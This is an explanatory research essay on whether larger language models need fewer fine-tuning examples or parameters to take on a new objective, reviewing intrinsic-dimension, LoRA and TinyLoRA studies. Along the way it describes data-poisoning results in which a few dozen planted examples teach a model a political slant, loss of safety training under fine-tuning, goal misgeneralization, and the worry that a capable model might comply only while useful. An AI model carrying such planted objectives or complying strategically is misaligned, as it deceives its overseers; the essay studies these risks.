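# Do larger pretrained models learn new objectives from fewer fine-tuning examples?

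## What it means to acquire a new objective, and how the cost is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text from a huge corpus and picks up broad knowledge and skill. Fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage, changes what the model does with that knowledge. It can sometimes work with only a thousand examples, or by changing less than one percent of the network. Some experiments suggest that larger models need less fine-tuning than smaller ones. Researchers don't yet know whether that holds in general, or whether a model trained this way acquires an objective or only a habit. Both questions are especially relevant to AI safety.

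### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that each set the strength of one connection. Model scale is the number of parameters, often several billion. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text. An algorithm measures the error over a small batch of examples, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Each such update of the weights is one gradient step. Pretraining repeats this process for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant.

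Suppose a city's waste office runs a chat model for residents and wants to give it a new objective of getting people to keep their phones in use for as long as possible. The office could use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which staff write several hundred conversations where a resident reports a problem such as a cracked screen and the answer explains how to get it repaired. Training then makes the model imitate those answers. The office could also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a person or program scores each one by how likely the resident is to keep the phone. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

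The chat model had already been fine-tuned extensively before the office got it. Part of that was safety training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably and to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help unlocking a stolen phone. The same network therefore has to serve both the new objective and the older ones.

### A behavior is not yet an objective

Suppose that after training the model recommends a repair whenever a resident mentions a cracked screen. That is a behavior, a pattern of outputs over some range of inputs. Having an objective requires more, because the model must pursue an outcome across varied situations, by varied means and against competing pressures.

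The training examples cannot show which of these the model has picked up or, if it is an objective, which one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls behavior "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as solving the corresponding task, and notes that the same behavior can be consistent with several goals. Residents who keep their phones usually save money, so the office's conversations fit the aim "save residents money" just as well, unless one involves a phone that costs more to repair than to replace. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real case, in which a game-playing agent that had learned to collect coins could still get through new levels but no longer pursued the coins. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) retells a related case. An agent that needed keys to open boxes was trained where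 keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them well past the number it could use.

If the waste office's model really has the objective, it should act on it in situations that no training example covered. For instance, it would raise the option of refurbishing old phones when asked to draft a company's budget for new staff phones. Trained behavior sometimes spreads like this. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that learned to follow instructions in English and then followed them in French as well. But sometimes the behavior hardly spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a model of four billion parameters on math problems whose final answers were in a box. On other kinds of question, such as gift advice, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When they added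 a sentence before each training answer saying that the final answer always goes in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. A filler sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, and they could not explain why. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that across 120 fine-tuned models, a behavior sometimes stayed within its training context and sometimes spread widely. They attribute the spread to changes in a default persona that the model shares across contexts.

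Spread alone is weak evidence, though, because a model that boxes every answer has a very general formatting habit and nothing one would call an aim. The use of new means distinguishes an aim from a habit. Ngo and colleagues reserve the word "goals" for outcomes that a system favors and plans for, which means that it predicts where each possible action would lead and regularly picks the actions that should bring those outcomes about. In a few systems, the parts that do this planning are easy to identify. PlaNet, their example, has one learned component that predicts what a sequence of actions will lead to and another that estimates the reward, and it picks actions by searching over possible sequences. A language model has no such labeled parts, and Ngo and colleagues leave open how far present networks plan in this sense. The practical test is to give the office's model access to a parts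 catalog or a booking system and see whether it uses that tool to keep phones working, even though no training conversation involved one.

Then there is persistence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, draw on psychology, which distinguishes habits from actions chosen for their outcomes and looks for goals that survive distraction. They asked models to stack blocks, for example into the tallest possible two-block tower, where the model must first find the tallest blocks by taking noisy measurements. From separate tests of each subtask they estimated how well a model could do with full use of its abilities, and defined goal-directedness as

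$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where $R_{\text{model}}$ is the model's average score, $R_{\text{random}}$ the score from random actions, and $R_{\text{able}}$ the best score within its measured abilities. A value of 1 means full use of ability and 0 means no better than chance, so a clumsy model can still score 1. Most of the models they tried in spring 2025 fell short, often because they took too few measurements once measuring was only one step in a larger job. Other tests toppled a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again, or slipped irrelevant encyclopedia text into the task. In all of these the goal came from the prompt, so the scores bear only indirectly on goals that come from training. The design of the tests is what carries over.

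The natural way to test an instilled objective is to give the model a contrary instruction. Suppose an electronics shop licenses the office's model and tells it to promote this month's new handset. The test is whether the model still steers people towards repair. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because a capable system might comply for as long as compliance is useful to it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about good behavior in general, calling it an increasingly weak signal of alignment as systems become more capable.

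Finally, an objective should survive later training on something else, such as the office's rules for bulky-waste collection. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with a 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to misbehave less in certain test scenarios. They continued training it on harmless, unrelated material, and at the worst point it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had also trained on synthetic documents before its fine-tuning lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

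*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and reflects only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. This objection is stronger against claims that goals are stored somewhere in the network than against tests of transfer, new means, resistance and survival, because each of those tests checks a prediction about the model's outputs. It is still a good reason not to rely heavily on any one test.

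### Four ways to count the cost

Researchers use four different units to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to get the desired result, and the claim that little is needed may be based on any of them.

- Examples: the number of separate items in the fine-tuning dataset.
- Trainable parameters: how many weights, or directions in the space of all weights, fine-tuning may change. Intrinsic dimension, the measure behind the view that larger models need a smaller change, belongs here.
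- Gradient steps: how many times training updates the weights. This equals the number of examples, times the number of passes over them, divided by the batch size.
- Bits of information: the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of the pretrained model, including any data or weights that the program has to carry with it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, call this length task complexity.

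These can diverge completely. For example, the office might train a small and a large model until both recommend repair equally often on a fixed set of new questions, with the following invented figures.

| | 1 billion parameters | 40 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | 100 |
| Passes over the examples | 3 | 30 |
| Gradient steps, at 10 examples each | 300 | 300 |
| Trainable parameters | 5 million (0.5%) | 40 million (0.1%) |
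| Bits, at 2,000 per example | 2 million | 200,000 |

The large model needs a tenth as many examples as the small one and the same number of steps. It has eight times as many trainable parameters, but they make up a fifth as large a share of its total. Each step takes roughly 40 times the computation, which raises the electricity bill. Someone could therefore accurately report from this table that fine-tuning a larger model requires less, the same amount, or more, depending on the measure used.

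The bits in the last row assume that the program contains the examples and repeats the training. If it contained the finished weight changes instead, at 16 bits per parameter, those would take 80 million bits for the small model and 640 million for the large one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues find a similar gap in real models. Earlier researchers had compressed fine-tuning updates to about one bit per parameter and taken this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. For a model with 3 × 10⁹ parameters, that is still about 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the size of the largest dataset in the comparison, which took up 3 × 10⁷. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every figure in bits is an upper bound.

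The number of examples used to teach a behavior can be counted in more than one way. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on sets of 5,000 examples, of which between 0.5% and 2% taught an unwanted behavior, such as a political slant, and the rest were ordinary. At the lowest rate, only 25 examples taught the behavior. With five passes and four examples per batch, each run works out to 6,250 gradient steps. The 25 examples are the relevant measure if the worry is someone slipping examples into a dataset, while the 5,000 examples and 6,250 steps are relevant to the price of the whole run. The number of examples also doesn't fully determine how far a behavior spreads. In the boxing experiment, that number stayed fixed, and a single added sentence made the behavior spread nine times as far.

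### What else changes when a model gets larger

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than parameter count, so size alone may not explain why they learn faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier progress in AI largely to a combination of larger models, more data and more computing power. A larger model has often been trained on more text, and on better-filtered text, than a smaller one. If it then learns a new behavior from fewer examples, the cause may be its pretraining data. Training both models on the same corpus does not fully solve the problem, because the smaller model then sees far more text per parameter. To separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, researchers need to hold size fixed and vary the amount of pretraining, as *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) does, for instance with a model of 30 million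 parameters.

A less obvious confound is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each gradient step. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) and earlier work report that the best rate for pretraining falls as models grow. For fine-tuning, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found almost no prior work on how the best rate changes with scale, and set out to measure it on nine models from two families. Bowen and colleagues used the same rate for every open model, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. If the best rate for fine-tuning also falls with size, their rate was relatively high for the larger models, which could explain some of the extra change they measured in those models. Too high a rate could also have made learning unstable and reduced the measured change.

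Models of different sizes may also have different training histories. In the Gemma 2 family, Bowen and colleagues found that the larger versions picked up less of the unwanted behavior, the opposite of their general trend. They suggest one possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a bigger one. They also say they cannot tell whether larger models learn from fewer examples in general or merely lose their safety training more easily. A cleaner comparison would use one family with a shared training history, tune the learning rate separately at each size, and count the examples needed to reach the same score.

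### Why the answer matters

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Bostrom allowed for exceptions (a very simple system may have no room for complex motivations) and added in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a system a chosen goal. The number of examples needed for fine-tuning is one measure of that ease. If a few hundred examples can replace a capable network's aim and leave its abilities intact, then part of the thesis holds in practice for trained networks, and anyone able to fine-tune such a model can redirect it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human values together with human knowledge.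 Replacing objectives with so few examples would count against that objection, but the objection would keep some of its force if this worked only for aims already common in human writing.

Researchers have defended three views of what happens when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a new objective. The first is that scale itself makes new behavior easier to instill, because a larger model needs a smaller change to reach the same result. The second is that fine-tuning only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, so how much fine-tuning is needed depends on whether the model already learned the wanted behavior. The third is that larger or longer-trained models tend to revert to their pretrained behavior, and new training either damages them or its effects fade. These views are partly compatible, because a model could learn a new behavior from a hundred examples and lose it after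 a hundred more.

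## The view that larger models need a smaller change: intrinsic dimension

The idea that larger models learn new behavior more easily came from an attempt to explain how a network with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a new task from a few thousand labeled examples without merely memorizing them. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) proposed in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that although fine-tuning may change every weight, a small number of adjustable values can determine all of those changes. They compared pretrained models of different sizes and found that the larger ones generally needed fewer of these values. They concluded that the more parameters a model has, "the less we need to represent a task."

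### A random slice through weight space

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduces the measure with a toy problem. An optimizer adjusts 1,000 numbers, divided into ten groups of 100, so that the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. There are only ten constraints, so from any solution there are 990 independent directions in which one can move and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension of the problem is the number of remaining directions, 1,000 − 990 = 10.

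Nobody can do this subtraction directly for a real network, because nobody knows the shape of the set of weights that solve its task. Li and colleagues estimate the answer by restricting training to a few random directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\theta_d$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the network's $D$ starting weights, and $\theta_d$ is a much shorter list of $d$ trainable numbers, all zero at the start. $P$ is a table of random numbers that converts those $d$ numbers into a change in all $D$ weights. Both $\theta_0$ and $P$ stay frozen. With $d = 2$, training adjusts only two numbers, and changing either one moves all the weights, each by its own fixed random multiple of the change. The experimenter starts with a small $d$, increases it, and records the smallest value that works.

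A search along a few random directions can find a solution if the set of solutions is large enough. If every point on an endless wall is a solution, almost any straight line through a person standing nearby, extended both ways, meets the wall, so one random direction is enough. If the solutions lie only along a long taut wire, a random line will almost certainly miss it, but a random flat sheet through the person will cross it, so the search needs two directions. The fewer dimensions the set of solutions has, the more directions the search needs. In the toy problem, the search first succeeded with exactly ten.

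Real networks rarely reach zero error, so Li and colleagues had to decide what counts as a solution. They chose 90% of the fully trained network's performance, because the $d$ needed to match it fully could change enormously with tiny differences in accuracy. The smallest $d$ that reaches this threshold is called $d_{90}$. For a network of 199,210 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, $d_{90}$ was about 750.

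Random directions are unlikely to be the best ones, so $d_{90}$ is an upper bound on the number of dimensions a task needs. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) used directions chosen to suit the task and came close to full fine-tuning, although the results were unstable until the method averaged over 16 starting points. When $d_{90}$ is low, the change is "small" in the sense that a few numbers are enough to specify it. The weights may still move far, because nothing limits how far training moves them along each direction.

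### Starting from a pretrained model

Li and colleagues started from random weights, but Aghajanyan and colleagues set $\theta_0$ to the weights of a pretrained language model, so that $d_{90}$ counts the dials needed for fine-tuning. With 1,000 dials, storing $P$ for RoBERTa-Large, which has about 330 million parameters, would take 1.3 terabytes of memory. They therefore used the Fastfood transform, which does the random mixing without storing $P$.

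They measured $d_{90}$ in two ways. Direct intrinsic dimension (DID) applies the formula above to the whole network at once. Structure-aware intrinsic dimension (SAID) adds a trainable multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each layer $i$:

$$\theta_i = \theta_{0,i} + \lambda_i P(\theta_{d-m})_i$$

The multipliers count towards the total number of trainable parameters. With $m = 24$ layers and 200 trainable parameters in total, 24 are multipliers, which leaves 176 for the random directions. Layers tend to specialize, and the multipliers let training concentrate the change in the layers that matter for the task.

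The first tests used two datasets, MRPC and QQP, in which the model must decide whether two pieces of text mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, each in a Base and a Large size. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. For each model and dataset, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 trainings with between 10 and 10,000 trainable parameters, and tried four learning rates in each.

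| $d_{90}$ | MRPC, SAID | QQP, SAID | MRPC, DID | QQP, DID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 322 | 774 |

The lowest figure, 207, is less than one adjustable number per million weights. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up about 6,600 bits, and anyone with the pretrained model and the seed for the random directions could use them to rebuild the fine-tuned model.

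### What the 90% threshold asks for

Suppose full fine-tuning gets a model to 85% accuracy on MRPC, the example figure Aghajanyan and colleagues use. The threshold is then 0.9 × 85 = 76.5%. Suppose also that restricted training reaches 71% with 100 dials, 75% with 200 and 78% with 400. If further runs reach 76% with 250 dials and 77% with 300, $d_{90}$ is between 250 and 300, and more runs can narrow the range.

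How demanding the 76.5% threshold is depends on the balance of the dataset. If two-thirds of the pairs were true paraphrases, a program that always answered "same meaning" would score 66.7%. Full fine-tuning would score 18.3 points above that baseline, while the threshold would be only 9.8 points above it. The model at $d_{90}$ would therefore achieve about 54% of the gain from full fine-tuning, rather than 90%. Requiring 90% of the gain would raise the threshold to 83.2%, and probably raise the number of dials as well.

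A bad model can also get a very low $d_{90}$ because it has learned almost nothing. If full fine-tuning reached only 74%, the threshold would be 66.6%, and the program that never reads its input would pass it.

None of this explains away the trend with size. A model that scores 90% with full fine-tuning has to reach 81%, so if larger models do better when fully fine-tuned, they meet a higher threshold with fewer adjustable parameters. But it does mean that 207 is only the number of adjustable parameters needed to become fairly good at spotting paraphrases.

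### The strongest case for the view

Two further experiments give much stronger evidence than a table of four models could. In one, Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its $d_{90}$ on six datasets every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily on all six, even though pretraining had never included any of these tasks. Harder tasks had a higher $d_{90}$ throughout. For example, it stayed higher for ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to trip up language models, than for Yelp Polarity, which only requires telling good reviews from bad. They describe pretraining as building a framework for compressing tasks, so that each new task takes a shorter description.

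The other experiment used SAID to compare public models of many sizes on MRPC. The conference version of the paper, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), lists 18 models from eight families, the largest being T5-3B, with about three billion parameters. $d_{90}$ tended to fall as the parameter count rose. Among models of around 100 million parameters, the pretraining method made a clear difference, and RoBERTa had the lowest $d_{90}$, but no method seemed to overcome the limits of a small parameter count.

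There is also a plausible mechanism. To pass the 90% threshold, training has to reach a region of good-enough weights, and a random slice through the starting point is more likely to hit that region if the region looks large from the starting point. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a simplified error surface shaped like a bowl. The number of dials needed depends on how many directions are steep, meaning that a small mistake in them raises the error a lot. It also depends on how far the solution is from the start and in which of those directions. Pretraining could therefore lower $d_{90}$ by starting the network closer to a solution or by leaving fewer steep directions to get right. A larger model might gain more from both. The paper does not claim that a few thousand numbers are enough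 to train every large network.

If all this is right, it would explain why a big network can learn from a small dataset. Aghajanyan and colleagues also derive a bound on the error on new inputs that tightens as $d$ falls. But they measured each $d_{90}$ in their table by training on the whole dataset, either 3,700 or 363,000 pairs, so these values measure how many adjustable parameters the model needs, not how many examples.

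### Size, or better pretraining?

The 18 models differ in pretraining text and method as well as in size, so the confound from the previous section applies here. According to the abstract, larger models have lower intrinsic dimension "after a fixed number of pre-training updates", but the models compared did not all have the same number of updates. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that the ideal experiment would use a single pretraining method and vary only the size, but that they could not afford to train so many models. They also report the same trend on other datasets and refer readers to an appendix, but the appendix contains only proofs.

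The paper's table shows how much pretraining matters. RoBERTa-Base is well under half the size of BERT-Large, yet its $d_{90}$ is lower in three of the four columns and equal in the fourth. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that no method seemed to overcome the limits of parameter count. The RoBERTa-Base trained from scratch also suggests that pretraining matters, since its $d_{90}$ kept falling while its size stayed the same.

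The cleaner comparison is between the two sizes within each family. The Large model needs fewer dials in seven of the table's eight such comparisons, with drops ranging from 14% for RoBERTa on QQP with SAID to 85% for BERT on QQP. The exception is BERT on MRPC with DID, where the Large model needs 2,493 dials and the Base model 1,861. Nearly all the figures in the table fall on a scale with steps of about 16%, so this is a rise of two steps. The table gives no margins of error, so both this rise and the 14% drop might be noise.

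Adding the layer multipliers cut BERT-Large's figure from 2,493 to 1,037, although the model and task were the same. Some other choice of directions might lower BERT-Base's figure by as much. Both figures are upper bounds, so a lower figure for one model doesn't prove that it needs fewer dimensions.

Li and colleagues trained 20 digit-recognition networks from scratch, the largest with 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest. Across the whole set, $d_{90}$ varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that may have been noise. Each extra weight added one more direction in which the solution could vary. If language models behave similarly, extra parameters don't change $d_{90}$ by themselves, and larger models have a lower $d_{90}$ because they get more out of pretraining. The view would then need amending to say that size helps only through what the model has already learned. However,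 these networks were tiny, with between about 40,000 and 960,000 weights, so the comparison with language models is loose.

The same result shows how percentages can mislead. A $d_{90}$ of 750 is 1.9% of the smallest network's weights and 0.08% of the largest's, so the share fell by a factor of 24 while the number of dimensions needed hardly changed.

Other measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that $d_{90}$ mostly reflects how well the starting network suits the task. LeNet, a small network designed for images, needed 290 dials for the digits, while a general-purpose network needed 750. When the researchers scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, LeNet needed 1,400 and the general-purpose network still needed 750. When they assigned the labels at random, so that a network had to memorize 50,000 arbitrary answers, $d_{90}$ rose to 190,000. Pretraining on text plausibly gives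 a language model a head start on language tasks, much as LeNet's design gives it a head start on images. If so, $d_{90}$ should be low for tasks that resemble what the model has already learned, but not for arbitrary new content.

### A different quantity with the same name

Some later papers report an "intrinsic dimension" of about 20 for both large and small language models, but they measure something different and don't test the size trend. As a model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B) called the input's representation. The representations of several thousand inputs form a cloud of points, and the cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the points vary. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper, for instance, sit in three-dimensional space but have an intrinsic dimension of two. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative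 Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. They note that Aghajanyan and colleagues studied the space of parameters, not representations.

The intrinsic dimension of a model's representations seems to have little to do with its size. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds values that often fall between 5 and 38 regardless of model size, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of about 19 to 22 in all six of its models. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) covers 58 models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, using a different definition that is also based on activations. None of these results supports or contradicts a fall in $d_{90}$, because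 none of them measures how many dimensions fine-tuning needs.

### Writing text instead of choosing a label

In all the tasks behind the size trend, the model picks one of two or three labels. The waste office from the previous section wants something very different, a model that holds conversations about repairs. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024) measured both labeling and writing tasks. RoBERTa needed $2^{13}$, or about 8,000, dials to judge whether one sentence follows from another, in line with the earlier findings. BART, a model of about $2^{27}$ (134 million) parameters, wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. It needed between $2^{24}$ and $2^{25}$ dials, or 17 to 34 million, when scored on single words shared with a reference summary, and as many dials as it had parameters when scored on shared pairs of words.

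Earlier researchers had missed this because memory limits kept them below 500,000 dials. Part of the gap between the two tasks may come from the threshold, since no constant answer gets close to 90% of a good summarizer's score. Schioppa also acknowledges that the result covers only one writing task and one model. Still, it shows that we can infer very little from the few hundred dials needed on MRPC about how many it takes to teach a model to write differently.

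Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, come closer to current practice. They fine-tuned two Gemma-3 models, with one and four billion parameters, on grade-school math problems, and varied the style of the worked answers. Instead of random directions they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and trains a small low-rank matrix added to it. They counted the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached a set accuracy on the training problems. Four of their 14 styles give an idea of the results:

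| Style of worked answer | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning written by a larger Gemma model | 7.34 million | 2.05 million |
| A short program that a computer then runs | 1.03 million | 1.49 million |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 1.03 million | 3.92 million |
| The answer alone | 119 million | 5,246 million |

(The last figure exceeds the size of the model because LoRA, at its largest setting, trains two full-sized matrices for each one that it adjusts.)

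The larger model needed fewer trainable parameters for five of the 14 styles and more for the other nine, which appears to count against the view. But the two models had different accuracy thresholds, 24.3% for the smaller and 63.0% for the larger. A shared threshold would lower the larger model's figures, perhaps enough to reverse the result for some of the nine styles. Prasad and colleagues conclude that larger models compress effective reasoning more efficiently, and that the pattern reverses when the worked answers are uninformative. The first conclusion depends heavily on the larger model's higher accuracy.

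Answer style had a much clearer effect than model size. For the same math problems, the larger model needed about 3,500 times as many parameters for the most demanding style as for the least demanding. No style differed between the two models by more than a factor of 90. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half of the one-or-two-sentence answers with incorrect reasoning, the number of parameters the larger model needed rose from 3.92 million to 2,730 million. They suggest that the styles needing few parameters are those to which the pretrained model already assigns high probability. This fits the view that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities at least as well as it fits the view that larger models need a smaller change.

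The best recent support for an effect of model size comes from RL. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models reached 95% of full fine-tuning performance in math with fewer trained parameters in absolute terms.

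## How small a weight update can be: low-rank adaptation across model sizes

Morris and colleagues count trained parameters in absolute terms, so their result supports the first view more directly than a falling percentage would. Their method is a cut-down form of LoRA, the low-rank adaptation that Prasad and colleagues used.

### What rank counts

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The low-rank matrix that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin ones:

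$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, then $B$ has 4,096 rows but only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. Their product is a matrix the same size as $W$, but every row is a multiple of $A$. Such an update can detect only one pattern in the input to $W$ and can shift the output only along one direction. Each additional rank adds one more pattern and one more direction.

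The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. A rank-1 update has 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.05% as many, and a rank-16 update has 131,072.

Doubling a matrix's width and height doubles the size of a rank-1 update, from 8,192 numbers to 16,384. Larger models have wider matrices and usually more of them, so the smallest possible LoRA grows with the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about three million parameters, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines. If rank 1 is enough for both a small and a large model, the large one has still had more parameters trained, and either might have needed far fewer. Rank alone therefore cannot show whether larger models need a smaller change.

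### An earlier test with two thresholds

Su, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoided this lower limit in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning* by placing any number of trainable parameters at arbitrary positions in the network. They compared a small and a large model from each of three older families, BERT, BLOOM and T5, on three labeling tasks.

They found two thresholds for the number of trained parameters. Above the high threshold, a model does about as well as with full fine-tuning. The larger model reached this threshold with fewer parameters in every family and on every task. Above the low threshold, a model beats random guessing. Any given model needed a similar number of parameters to reach it on every task, but larger models needed more. The large BERT needed 800 to 3,200, compared with 400 to 1,600 for the small one, and the large T5 needed 7,900 to 8,500,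 compared with 800 to 7,900 for the small one.

So the effect of model size depended on the performance standard. Performance jumped to between 80% and 90% of full fine-tuning almost as soon as the number of trainable parameters passed the low threshold, so an 80% cutoff would probably have favored the smaller models. The 90% cutoff in $d_{90}$ is at the top of that jump. But the low threshold may have little to do with learning the task. BLOOM and T5 write out their answers, so random guessing scores 0%, and a model can score higher just by learning which labels to write.

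### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues build their method, TinyLoRA, on an earlier variant called LoRA-XS. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into pairs of an input pattern and an output direction, each with a strength. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest pairs of the pretrained matrix, stored in $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$, and trains only a small $r \times r$ table $R$ that recombines them:

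$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top$$

The number of trainable parameters no longer depends on the width of the matrix. At $r = 1$ it is one per matrix, but Llama-3 70B has 80 layers of seven matrices each, so the minimum is still 560. TinyLoRA goes lower in two ways. It replaces $R$ with a mixture of fixed random tables $P_i$,

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i$$

so that only the $u$ numbers $v_i$ are trainable, and it lets many matrices share the same numbers. If all of them share a single one, the whole update is one number.

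Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven matrices each, or 196 in all. If each matrix uses one number, about 15 matrices share each of the 13 trained numbers. Training adjusts these numbers much as it did in the $d_{90}$ experiments, but TinyLoRA's numbers act through directions that are already strong in the pretrained weights, whereas Aghajanyan and colleagues used random directions.

The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school word problems. In each of three passes, the model wrote four answers to every problem. An answer earned a reward only if its result exactly matched the correct one, and training made an answer more likely if it scored better than the others in its group. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged over three random seeds. They also ran SFT on written solutions.

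| Trained parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The smallest updates barely helped the smaller Qwen2.5 models.

### Where the model started

How impressive 91% is depends on the model's score before fine-tuning. The paper's text gives 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model, a gain of 15 points, but its results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The Weekly Kaitchup's *LoRA but with Only 13 Parameters??*, a practitioner's review, describes a rise from about 88% to 91%. In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the model's developers report 91.6% with no further training, slightly above its score after fine-tuning 13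 parameters.

The lower baseline fits better with Morris and colleagues' report that training a single parameter raised performance by 4%. From 88.2%, that gain would already have taken the model past the 91% it reached with 13 parameters. This counts against the simplest explanation, a mix-up between two rows. The table takes its untrained scores from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the two baselines may come from different prompts or scoring rules. If so, some of the 15-point gain could come from learning to present answers in the form the scorer accepts.

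Whether SFT with 13 parameters helped also depends on the starting accuracy. It gained seven points if the model started at 76%, but made the model worse if it started at 88.2%. RL scored eight points higher than SFT in either case.

The higher baseline would also undermine the finding that larger Qwen2.5 models need fewer parameters, at least on GSM8K. In the table, full fine-tuning takes the 7-billion-parameter model to 91.7%. If the threshold is 95% of that score, or 87.1%, a model that starts at 88.2% passes it with no training. The 3-billion-parameter model starts at 76.0% and would have to reach 82.7%. The larger model could then appear to need fewer parameters only because it started above its threshold.

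A second experiment gives better evidence, because the models started well below their final scores. Here they trained on 8,523 harder problems and took six math tests. The average scores show how much of the gain from full fine-tuning each small update achieved:

| Model | Trained parameters | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 252 | 80% |
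| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 29% |

The larger general model achieved more with fewer parameters, even when measured by gain instead of final score. This is the paper's strongest support for an effect of size, although it compares only two sizes, and the full fine-tuning scores again come from the earlier paper. However, the math-specialized model in the last row is as large as the one above it, but training the same 196 parameters achieved only a third as much of the gain. What a model learned before fine-tuning clearly matters here, possibly more than a doubling in size.

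### Qwen, Llama and mathematics

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. Llama reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 trained parameters but barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 60% and that of Qwen 74%. The researchers suggest that architecture or pretraining may explain the difference, but they don't settle which.

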